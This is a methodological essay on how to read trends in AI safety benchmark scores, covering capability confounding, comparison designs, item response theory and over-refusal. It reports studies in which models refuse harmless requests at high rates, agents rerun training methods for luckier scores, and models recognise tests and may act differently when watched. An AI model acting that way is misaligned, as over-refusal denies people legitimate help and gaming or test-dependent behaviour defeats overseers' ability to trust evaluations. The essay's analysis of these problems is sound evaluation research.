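Here $z_{ij}$ is model *i*'s standardised score on benchmark *j*. Principal component analysis chooses the weights $w_j$, whose squares must add up to 1, to spread the models out as much as possible. The resulting score captured 71% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

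Ren and colleagues then expressed every safety score so that higher meant safer, and calculated its rank correlation with the capability score.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
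| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to bypass refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the benchmarks in the study were closely correlated with capability, but it is hard to tell which ones from their names. In BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation is 0.77 for questions that include enough context to answer them and −0.37 for questions that don't.

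The scoring rule can matter just as much. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. On the same language questions, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with one measure of calibration, the Brier score, but only 0.20 with another, root mean squared calibration error. The Brier score also includes a term for accuracy. For a model that always claims confidence *c* and is right exactly that often, this term is *c*(1 − *c*), which is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 90%. A 60% model and a 90% model of this kind are both perfectly calibrated, but the 90% model gets the better (lower) Brier score because it is more accurate.

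Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability and that designers look for safety properties that don't correlate with it. They also ask developers to claim improved safety only when it has improved by more than capability gains alone would explain. They doubt that norms about how to use a benchmark will be enough, because researchers have abandoned such norms before.

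A strong negative correlation between capability and safety scores is as much of a problem for interpreting a trend as a strong positive one. More capable models know more about biology, so their safety scores on WMDP tend to be worse. A method that removed some dangerous knowledge could work as intended, and scores could still fall as models became more capable.

### Objections to the capability correlations

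A high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures capability, because developers with more money may both train more capable models and spend more on safety. There is some evidence against this explanation for two of the benchmarks. Base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants, show correlations of 0.70 on TruthfulQA and 0.64 on MT-Bench, which spending on later safety training can't explain.

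The correlations are also less precise than their two or three digits suggest. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 0.40 low. If Discrim-Eval was run on all 26 chat models and the models were independent, the approximate 95% interval around its 0.33 correlation with capability would run from −0.06 to 0.64. Some benchmarks with correlations classed as low could therefore be fairly strongly correlated with capability.

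A more basic objection is that safety gained through capability still counts, because a user who gets fewer false answers benefits whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues reply that problems which shrink as models grow need less attention from safety researchers, and that capability also brings new dangers. The objection is a good reason not to dismiss a benchmark just because its scores follow capability. It doesn't help a developer who wants to credit a particular method, since the score might have risen without that method.

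The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and at least one pattern may have changed since then. More capable models were more sycophantic in the older data, but among the 60 models that Parikh tested in 2026, more capable models gave in to pressure less often. The two tests used different questions, which may partly explain the difference. Even so, an analyst should recalculate the correlation for the models in the trend.

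Newer safety tests correlate with each other much less than capability benchmarks do. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al.) compared results on many alignment tests for OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average correlation between two tests was only 0.11, and the first principal component captured 28% of the variation. We therefore can't infer much about one safety benchmark's correlation with capability from another's.

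### Adjusting for capability

An analyst can fit the score against release date and capability together:

$$y = a + b \times \text{date} + c \times \text{capability} + e$$

The slope *b* then estimates how much scores change over time among equally capable models. This works well if the sample includes old models that were capable for their time and new ones that aren't.

Usually date and capability rise together, which is called collinearity. The regression can use only the part of the variation in date that capability doesn't predict. For a correlation *r* between the two, that part is 1 − *r*², so the standard error of *b* grows by a factor of

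$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

if the scatter around the fit stays the same. A correlation of 0.98 leaves 4% of the variation and multiplies the standard error by about 5. The analyst would need about 25 times as many models to get the original precision back. With Parikh's correlation of 0.92, the factor is 2.6, which helps explain why neither adjusted correlation was significant.

The adjustment is nearly useless within a single family. A factor of 5 would raise the standard error of family A's slope from 1.41 to about 7 points. The extra predictor also leaves only one degree of freedom, so the 95% interval would extend about 90 points either side of the estimate.

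The other limit remains even with thousands of models. If the intervention itself makes a model more capable, adjusting for capability removes part of its effect. Suppose a method raises the safety score by 6 points and a capability index by 1 point, and each point on the index adds 2 points to the safety score. The adjusted estimate is 4 points, which is the improvement in safety beyond what the capability gain would produce. A developer deciding whether to use the method needs the full effect of 6 points.

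Adjusting for capability measured before the intervention avoids this problem. A developer could use each base model's score from before safety training, but outsiders seldom have access to those scores.

### Comparing with families that didn't change

An analyst can use families without the method to estimate how scores would have changed without it, instead of adjusting for everything that changed over time. In the twelve-model example, families B and C could provide this estimate if they never adopted the method.

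| Family | Average, generations 0 and 1 | Average, generations 2 and 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (method from generation 2) | 65.5 | 73.5 | 8 |
| B | 78.5 | 82.5 | 4 |
| C | 52.5 | 56.5 | 4 |

The difference in differences is family A's change minus the average change in the other two, or 8 − 4 = 4 points. It removes any improvement that all three families shared.

This makes the method look better than family A's own trend did, but that trend is a poor standard of comparison because it was fitted partly to the two models that had the method. A sudden rise of *d* points at generation 2 increases the fitted slope by 0.4*d* and the predicted rise between the two averages by 0.8*d*, so the comparison counts 80% of the method's effect as part of the trend.

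The estimate of 4 points depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the method, family A's score would have changed by as much as the average of B and C. Nobody can observe that, but the earlier generations offer a partial check. From generation 0 to generation 1, before A had the method, A rose by 9 points, C rose by 7 and B fell by 3, so A gained 7 points more than the average of the others. If that advantage had continued over the next two generations, A would have gained 14 points more than their average without the method. It gained only 4 more, so on this reading the method lowered A's score.

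An analyst can't tell which interpretation is right from one noisy score change per family. The analyst needs scores from several generations before the intervention to see whether the families were on parallel trends.

The result also depends on whether change is measured in points or in odds. Families B and C both rose by 4 points, but the odds of a safe response rose by 29% in B and 18% in C, so trends that are parallel in points need not be parallel in odds. A comparison family near 100% has little room to improve, which would make the method look better than it is.

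Parallel trends can fail for reasons unrelated to scale. A developer may adopt a method because its last model scored unusually badly, in which case the next would probably have scored better even without the method. Or the other developers may adopt the same method without disclosing it, which would hide some of its effect.

Even if the assumption holds, three families provide very little evidence. If models scatter around their lines as before, the 4-point difference has a standard error of about 3.9. For a permutation test, suppose the method had no effect and each of the three families was equally likely to adopt it. Treating B or C as the adopter gives a difference of −2. Family A's difference of 4 is the largest of the three, so the p-value is 1/3, the lowest possible with one adopter among three families. Reaching 0.05 with a single adopter requires at least 20 families.

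### Stronger designs

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by running experiments in which they decide which models get the method. The designs below are ordered from weakest to strongest, and from the third row on, each adds to the one above it.

| Design | What it helps rule out | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| One family before and after | Very little | Everything else that changed |
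| Comparison with families that didn't change | Changes shared by all families | Changes specific to one family |
| Same base model with and without the method | Differences in developer, date and starting capability | The effect of extra training of any kind |
| The same, with a compute-matched baseline | Effects of extra training | Luck in a single training run |
| The same, with several seeds | Luck in a single run | How the effect depends on the amount |
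| The same, with graded doses | A difference that doesn't depend on the amount | Whether other models respond in the same way |
| The same, in several families | Peculiarities of one base model | Families and sizes that nobody tested |

A compute-matched baseline receives the same amount of extra training as the safety-trained model, but on ordinary data. Without it, the researcher can't tell whether the safety data helped or whether any extra training would have.

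A seed is the number that sets a program's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Two training runs with different seeds produce slightly different models. Thousands of test responses from one run with the intervention and one without it can precisely measure the difference between those two models, but not how much of that difference would recur in a second pair of runs. If scores vary between runs of the same kind with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points. With five runs of each kind, the difference between the average scores has a standard error of 1.3 points.

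A researcher might also test graded doses, training models with 0%, 2%, 4% and 6% safety data and fitting their scores against the percentage. A slope in this experiment is much stronger evidence about causes than a slope against release date, because the researcher chose each model's dose. With one run per dose and the same variation between runs, a slope would typically have to reach about 3.8 points per step to be significant, compared with about 0.8 with five runs per dose.

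### Rewarding good behaviour at OpenAI

Jagadeesh and colleagues used a compute-matched baseline to test a form of reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give responses that a grader scores highly. They wrote descriptions of 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate difficult conversations in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. They then trained two models from the same starting point, one on only the standard training data and the other with 5% of that data replaced by the new conversations, where graders rewarded it for showing the traits.

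The second model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety, honesty and usefulness in health, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 30 improvements and 3 declines were significant.

To test whether the conversations alone caused the improvement, another training run used the same 5% of data but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. None of ten representative tests improved significantly, whereas rewarding the traits improved seven of them. This is strong evidence that the reward mattered, which a before-and-after trend couldn't have provided.

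Two more runs tested whether the model had improved only because it had practised the subjects of the tests. A model trained without health or science conversations still improved on health tests. Another, whose trait training covered only health, beat the baseline on 17 of 19 other tests. On one coding test, its score for avoiding tricks that satisfy the grader without doing the task rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

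The error bars in the main charts cover variation between test samples, so they don't show how much the results would differ if training were repeated. All 53 tests were run on the same two models, so they aren't independent experiments either. However, three separately trained models with trait rewards improved, while the one rewarded for helpfulness stayed close to the baseline, which would be surprising if large differences between runs were common.

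The intervention also raised accuracy by 4.7 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and by 7.1 points on a software engineering test, so some of the safety gain may have come through capability. The new model also refused more often than the baseline, in 23.9% of responses on the alignment tests compared with 13.2%, and in 2.7% of everyday chats compared with 1.5%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept only prompts that neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusal explains at most part of the gain.

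On 16 tests built from real user conversations, the average gain was 3.6 points. The average across all 53 tests was 9.1, so the other 37 must have averaged about 11.5. Ordinary conversations may show smaller gains because they leave less room for improvement, but the gap is still a reason not to expect 9 points in everyday use.

Another comparison in the same study lacked a matched baseline. The researchers trained models to give bad medical advice and measured how far their behaviour worsened elsewhere. On three broad alignment tests, the score of the model with trait training fell by 0.26 less on average than that of the comparison model. But the comparison model hadn't had any of the reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning in general, rather than the trait rewards, might have made good behaviour harder to undo.

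### Picking the best of many methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner made a much larger comparison of models before and after training. In this project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Each method trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour. The agents used the scores on three to five benchmarks per problem to improve the next method.

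Across all runs, the agents produced 1,601 methods. The winner for each problem was the best of roughly 150, which inflates its score for the same reason that selective release does. If 150 methods were equally good and had independent errors, the best score would be about 2.6 standard errors above the true value. A monitor also caught 39 attempts to cheat, and in 26 of them an agent reran a method in the hope of a luckier score.

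To deal with selection, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per problem from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. They then used the hidden scores to choose among the leading methods, and retested the chosen ones with automated conversations that had played no part in the choice. The methods beat the untrained model in almost every case, and the gains on the hidden benchmarks held in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents could optimise only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, which is good evidence that optimising for a single test can mislead.

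The comparison with an untrained model does not show whether some other half-hour of training would have helped. A more serious concern is that the winning methods may have reduced capability. The researchers rejected a method only if its 95% interval on a capability test lay entirely below the original model's interval, so a method could pass even if its score fell by just under roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

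Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. The five problems with the largest falls include jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. A model that follows all instructions less reliably might do better on both tests, so part of the safety gain could be a side effect of lost capability.

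### Reminders and medical training

The paired tests by Nakao and Takemoto cover more models but much smaller changes. They compared 14 medical models with the general-purpose originals and found no significant overall difference. Violation rates averaged 3.4 points lower after medical training, but the direction of the change depended on the developer. The UltraMedical models became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models became less safe. In Google's MedGemma series, the small model got worse and the large one improved. Medical fine-tuning therefore seems to be several different interventions, and their average effect is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them.

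They also tested Self-Reminder, which tells the model to be responsible in sentences added to the system prompt and the user's message. They applied it to the 17 models that had violated medical ethics in more than 80% of their responses. The average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%, with a decrease in 15 of the 17 models (p = 0.001).

Choosing models for their bad scores can create a false improvement. Some of them will have scored badly by chance, and their scores will tend to be better on a second test. This is called regression to the mean. Here it can explain almost nothing, because the models varied so widely. The violation rates of all 72 models had a standard deviation of 27.8 points, while the chance error in a rate of 90% on 270 instructions is about 1.8. The expected fall is roughly the ratio of the two variances times the distance from the overall average of 54.4%:

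$$\frac{1.8^2}{27.8^2} \times (90.1 - 54.4) \approx 0.15$$

That is 0.15 points, compared with an observed fall of 5.5. The two tests also used the same instructions and, where possible, a temperature of zero, which makes chance an even less likely explanation for the fall.

The result is therefore good evidence that the added text reduced violations in these models. It doesn't show that the wording mattered, since the researchers didn't test a neutral sentence of the same length, and it doesn't apply to the safer models they left out. The benefit was also small, and in one model, MedGemma 4B, the added text raised the refusal rate for harmless instructions from 7.0% to 96.3%.

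### Falling misalignment scores in 2025

In the post *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, draws on automated audits of released models. He had worried that more reinforcement learning would make models deceptive, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, from late 2025, did much better in the audits than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, from May of that year. He now thinks that developers can manage such problems as they scale up reinforcement learning, and that simple interventions are very effective.

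The trend supports the first conclusion better than the second. If more reinforcement learning inevitably made models worse, scores should have worsened as developers used more of it. They improved, at least on this measure, which counts against the prediction whatever caused the improvement.

Crediting Anthropic's interventions requires a comparison, most obviously with other companies. OpenAI's and Google's models improved too, and Leike rates GPT-5.2 about level with Opus 4.5. A difference-in-differences estimate might therefore show little improvement specific to Anthropic. The companies may all have introduced similar measures, or another shared factor, such as greater capability, may have helped. The audit scores can't separate these explanations.

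The people making the models also used the audit as a guide. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, quotes Leike as saying that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on". Having such a metric is a good reason to build an audit, but optimizing for it makes the scores less independent as evidence. Selection also affects the trend's starting point, because early versions of Opus 4 had record rates of deception and Anthropic fixed most of this before release. The trend line shows released models, so it partly measures how well Anthropic found and fixed problems beforehand.

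Leike has better evidence for particular interventions. Anthropic added training data aimed at agentic misalignment, in which a model acting on its own does something harmful to reach a goal. He writes that the problem fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. General progress is less able to explain a sudden change in the targeted behaviour than a gradual rise in an overall score. Anthropic also removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to notice it was being tested, and the final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. This makes it less likely that the model was behaving well only for the auditors. Neither account describes a comparison model trained identically except for that one change, which would have been stronger evidence.

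Rinehart further concludes from the same scores that competition between companies has encouraged better alignment. The scores provide no comparison between more and less competition. Rinehart also says that xAI is "a different story altogether", although it competes in the same market.

How far the trend will continue is a separate question. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that some researchers have become much more optimistic. One of them, David Dalrymple, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. But Leike and two other researchers it cites, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt, all expect harder problems when models become much more capable than people. Much of researchers' progress has depended on still being able to read and check most of what today's models do, and a slope fitted to these models can't show what will happen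 once researchers lose that ability.

### Conditions for a causal claim

For family A's developer to say that the new method improved its benchmark score, an experiment would have to meet these conditions:

1. The models with and without the method start from the same base model and receive the same amount of training.
2. The researchers decide which runs get the method before seeing any scores, and they report every run.
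3. There are enough runs of each kind to measure the variation between them, and the analysis counts runs, not responses.
4. The final scores come from test items that played no part in training the models or choosing the method.
5. The judge, prompts and settings are the same for every model.
6. The researchers also report changes in capability and over-refusal, and they give the full effect before any adjustment for capability.
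7. The claim covers only the families and model sizes in which the effect appeared.

Outsiders usually have only the released models. To show that a method raised scores, they need the exact date when each developer adopted it, several model generations before that date in which scores moved in parallel across families, and enough families without the method for a permutation test to reach the chosen significance level. Otherwise, they can say only that the score rose after the developer introduced the method.

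## When a better score means a safer model

Even if family A's developer has shown experimentally that its new training method raised the benchmark score, the model might be no safer. It might now refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones, or behave well only when it recognises a test. The benchmark might also have poor construct validity, meaning it doesn't really measure what its designers intended.

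Poor validity is common. Gautam and colleagues cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks in which disputed definitions and reused data were the norm. They add that a benchmark for a behaviour doesn't necessarily provide valid evidence about deployment, when a model is used outside tests.

### Putting different tests on one scale

If an old model took one set of requests and a new model took a harder set, an analyst can't compare their percentages directly.

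Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the items along with the ability of the models. In its two-parameter form, the chance that model *m* responds safely to item *j* is

$$P_{mj} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a safe response is 50%. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how sharply that chance rises around this point. A model one unit above an item's difficulty has a 73% chance of responding safely if the discrimination is 1, and a 95% chance if it is 3.

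Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1. The old model handles 80% of its items safely, and they have a difficulty of −1. The new model handles only 50% safely, but its items have a difficulty of 1. Solving the formula for ability gives

$$\theta = b + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is −1 + 1.39 = 0.39 for the old model and 1 + 0 = 1 for the new one. The new model is ahead despite its lower percentage.

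The comparison works only if the difficulties of both sets of items are on the same scale. That requires the sets to share some items, or some models to have answered both. Without such a link, an analyst can't tell a harder test from a less safe group of models. The method also assumes that each item is equally difficult for every generation and that all the items measure a single ability. The second assumption fails for safety as a whole.

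### Several kinds of safety

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied this method to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. For the 134 models with complete scores, they then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations between the eight abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three 77%.

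| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Specialised text-scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Search for set phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both consist of harmful requests, and models' abilities on them had a correlation of 0.89. Both were negatively correlated (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which gives higher scores to models that answer harmless requests that look harmful. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01).

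The usual criteria disagreed on the number of factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only "at least two" as a robust conclusion. The three factors match the three scoring methods exactly, so part of the separation between factors may come from how the benchmarks label responses.

Other evidence also suggests that scoring methods matter this much. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared how benchmarks rank 53 models. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a language model judge predicted agreement between two benchmarks' rankings better than sharing a concept did. But HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard both use such judges, so a difference in scoring method doesn't explain their negative correlation.

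A developer that averages several benchmarks can report progress while one component of safety gets worse. Suppose family A's new model gains 10 points on each of two harmful-request benchmarks and loses 12 on an over-refusal benchmark. The average of the three rises by 2.7 points. If the developer gave equal weight to harmful-request refusal and over-refusal, the average would fall by 1 point.

Reversing the sign of OR-Bench-Hard makes it agree with the other refusal benchmarks, raising the average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from −0.18 to 0.78. However, the combined score then measures strictness, and a stricter model isn't always better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the separate abilities and justifying the weights in any average.

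Some components can also lag when overall safety improves. Giskard's *In-depth Analysis*, which covers more than 50 models, describes newer models as generally safer but finds no progress on misinformation, factual accuracy or resistance to harmful requests hidden in codes.

### Stricter or better at telling requests apart

A model can refuse more harmful requests because it has become better at telling them from harmless ones, or because it refuses more of everything. Signal detection theory separates the two. Imagine that a model assigns each request a level of suspicion and refuses everything above a threshold. Suspicion follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for each kind of request, and harmful requests average *d* higher than harmless ones. Then

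$$d = z(\text{share of harmful requests refused}) - z(\text{share of harmless requests refused})$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, such as 0 for 50%.

Family A's score rose from 61% to 78%. If all its safe responses were refusals and *d* stayed at 2, a lower refusal threshold alone could have produced that rise, and over-refusal would have gone from about 4% to 11%. If over-refusal had instead stayed at about 4%, *d* would have risen from 2 to 2.5, and the model would have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The score on harmful requests is the same in both cases, so readers also need the over-refusal rate to distinguish them.

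Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each of their 270 harmful instructions as a harmless one and counted explicit refusals. The average over-refusal rate was 11.9%. Across all 72 models, this rate was almost unrelated to the violation rate, so the safer models weren't simply refusing everything. The two rates had strong negative correlations within Claude and Gemini, which suggests a trade-off, but with seven models in each family, the approximate 95% intervals are wide (−0.98 to −0.4 for Claude and −0.97 to −0.2 for Gemini).

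Both patterns could arise if families differ greatly in *d*. A higher *d* lowers both rates, which would offset the trade-off between them in the full sample. Models in the same family may be more alike in *d* and differ mainly in their thresholds.

Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, both more than the other Claude models. An analyst who reported only Claude's falling violation rate would have missed this. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro also had high over-refusal rates (46.3% and 34.4%), but later Gemini releases had much lower ones. A hospital robot that refuses a harmless instruction can leave a patient without help, so over-refusal can itself be a safety problem.

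Desai and colleagues, like Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, found a strong trade-off even across many families. The choice of harmless requests may explain the difference. OR-Bench-Hard uses harmless requests that look harmful, which a strict model is likely to refuse. Most of the models that Nakao and Takemoto tested refused fewer than 10% of the harmless instructions, which left less variation in refusal rates to correlate with other measures.

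### Benchmarks that disagree

Two benchmarks with the same stated purpose can rank models differently. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of refusal, bias and safety detection, and found that rankings within each category often agreed only weakly, with some negative correlations. A word such as "bias" can cover several behaviours that may not occur together, so this disagreement doesn't show which benchmarks are bad.

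Some safety benchmarks seem to measure something other than safety. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Recent commercial releases often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result, so a rising trend in those scores could reflect better reasoning and no change in bias.

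In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran five benchmark suites on 26 small models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. The rankings varied considerably between suites. For example, Google's Gemma 2 2B did well on HarmBench, AIR-Bench 2024 and BBQ, but Llama 3.2 led on Simple Safety Tests. On AIR-Bench 2024, two smaller versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, scored as safer than the larger ones.

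Much of the instability came from responses that scored 0.5 because they were neither clearly harmful nor clearly safe, such as gibberish. In a comparison of 16 of the models, a GPT judge labelled 55% of the responses on HarmBench and 6% on Simple Safety Tests as unclear. Shaik and colleagues then recalculated the rankings, counting the unclear responses as harmful, safe or something in between, or leaving them out. A model's rank varied by an average of 7.4 places on HarmBench and less than one place on Simple Safety Tests.

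Giving unclear responses half credit can also hide a decline in safety. Suppose one model gives 20% safe, 20% harmful and 60% unclear responses, and its successor gives 45% safe, 45% harmful and 10% unclear. Both score 50%, although harmful responses have more than doubled.

Shaik and colleagues suggest also reporting the score multiplied by the share of clear responses. In this example the adjusted scores would be 20% and 45%, so the successor would look much better. They present the adjusted score as a diagnostic, not a measure of safety, but the three separate percentages are easier to interpret.

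### When models recognise the test

A trend is also hard to interpret if newer models recognise tests more often. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to Anthropic's technical report, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and was far more aware of its situation than earlier models. Willison (2025) quotes a similar report on Claude Haiku 4.5, for which Anthropic withheld the full results of tests for extreme behaviour such as blackmail because the model often remarked that it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

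Counting such remarks measures recognition imperfectly. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, says that Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more of them than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in their wording, not to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. An analysis of Mythos Preview's internal activity found signs of this in about 29% of conversations in the main behavioural test set.

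Recognition can create a trend by itself. If a model recognises a share *q* of the items, and its safe-response rate is *r* on those items and *u* on the others, its score is

$$u + q(r - u)$$

Suppose *u* is 70% and *r* is 90% in every generation, while *q* rises from 0% to 20%, 40% and then 60%. The scores are then 70%, 74%, 78% and 82%, a slope of 4 points per generation, even though the models have not changed how they treat requests they don't recognise as tests.

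It isn't clear that *r* is always higher than *u*. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, write that recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The most detailed evidence comes from *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 35 open-weight models on 200 harmful requests, varying the description of the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and 13.2% of those that mentioned a grader. But compliance was lowest, at 12.2%, when the prompt said the situation was real.

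On average, the models were at least as careful in a supposedly real situation as in a graded one. That doesn't support a general rule that benchmark results are an optimistic upper bound on safety, as Nayan and colleagues describe them. In one Llama model, shifting internal activity towards a pattern associated with tests raised the rate of harmful responses by 7.5 points. But telling a model that a situation is real isn't the same as deploying it, and the effects varied widely. Calling the request hypothetical barely changed average compliance but raised it by 30 points in one Qwen model.

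Models' ability to recognize tests doesn't necessarily grow with every measure of progress. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) links this ability to model size, but Nayan and colleagues found that size had only a weak effect and that training models to follow instructions mattered more. Of their 37 models, 24 could tell test conversations from real ones better than chance. Some apparently relied on the format. Several of the models that had done well fell to about chance when the researchers put real requests in a test-like format and test requests in a casual one.

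Response patterns can reveal some test-specific behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then looked for improbable combinations, such as safe responses to hard items and unsafe responses to easy ones. At a threshold that flagged 10% of normal models, this method caught 90% of runs where the extra caution applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, but only 35% of runs where it applied to every item.

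Comparing a model's ability with its own earlier estimate caught 84% of the runs in which the model was cautious on every item. This check works for a model that is supposed to be unchanged, but it can't validate a trend across generations, because a new model that really was safer would show the same rise in ability.

### Leaked, easy and outdated items

Suppose 100 of the 400 requests leak into the training data, and a new model handles all 100 safely but only 70% of the other 300. Its score is 77.5%, which is 7.5 points higher than that of a model that handles 70% of all the requests safely. Item response theory doesn't solve this problem. The leaked items have become easier only for new models, so the method overestimates those models' ability.

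Saturation occurs when most models are close to the maximum score. Under the two-parameter formula, the information an item provides about a model's ability is $a^2P(1-P)$. An item the model has a 99% chance of handling safely provides about 25 times less information than an equally discriminating item with a 50% chance.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on the Anthropic Red Team benchmark. These models' ability estimates still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, which Spagliardi and colleagues take as evidence that the method can separate models near the ceiling. The method uses the items' difficulty as well as the number of failures. But a score of 99.9% on 1,000 items means a single unsafe response. An estimate at the top of the range therefore depends heavily on very few responses, any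 of which the judge could have mislabelled.

A fixed set of attacks can become outdated even if scores are far below the maximum. Once attacks are public, developers can train later models to resist them, while attackers move on to new ones. A rising score then shows better resistance to old attacks but may be weak evidence of resistance to current ones.

Attacks can also work better on newer models. Giskard found that larger models were generally safer but not better at resisting encoded requests, because they were also better at decoding them. A small model may appear to resist such an attack only because it can't understand the request.

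### Scores and behaviour in deployment

Few published studies compare safety scores with what models do after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, used real ChatGPT conversations to estimate how often a new model would misbehave, then compared the estimates with the model's behaviour after release. It also tested two simpler predictions, one based on the previous model's record and one based on deliberately challenging prompts. For behaviours whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than one of these in 8 of 11 comparisons and more accurate than the other in all 4.

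In the simulation, models showed signs of recognising a test about as often as in actual use, which wasn't true of traditional evaluations. This is good evidence for testing on realistic conversations. OpenAI notes that the evidence is limited to 20 categories of behaviour in one series of ChatGPT models. It also doesn't show that a rise in a standard safety benchmark score predicts safer use.

Outsiders can't repeat the study without access to private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) proposes using public chat data instead, since handwritten test prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or easy to recognise.

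### Checking whether the improvement carries over

The best protection against leaks is a set of held-out items that nobody has published or used in training. These items may be harder than the public ones, so the analyst should look at how the gap between the two scores changes from one model to the next. Suppose an older model scores 70% on public items and 66% on held-out items, and a newer one scores 82% and 69%. The gap has grown from 4 points to 13, so 9 of the 12 points gained on the public items didn't carry over to the held-out ones.

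With 400 items in each set, that 9-point change has a standard error of about 4.5 points, or less if the analyst compares the models item by item. A few dozen held-out items would therefore not be enough. Running the test on a company's servers also exposes the items to that company, so the analyst may need new ones for later model generations.

A second benchmark of the same behaviour should use different items and, if possible, a different scoring method. Otherwise the two benchmarks may agree because they share a judge. The analyst has to choose the second benchmark before seeing its scores, since benchmarks agree so weakly that it is easy to find one that supports the claim. If the two disagree, the analyst can claim an improvement only on the one that rose.

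Realistic settings include the software around the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested scaffolds, which are programs that divide a task into steps and pass them to a model. One type of scaffold caused an extra failure in every 14 cases, about 7 points, which is more than family A gains in a generation. But across the whole experiment, the scaffold's overall effect explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Testing the set-up people will use is more informative than adjusting every score by a standard amount.

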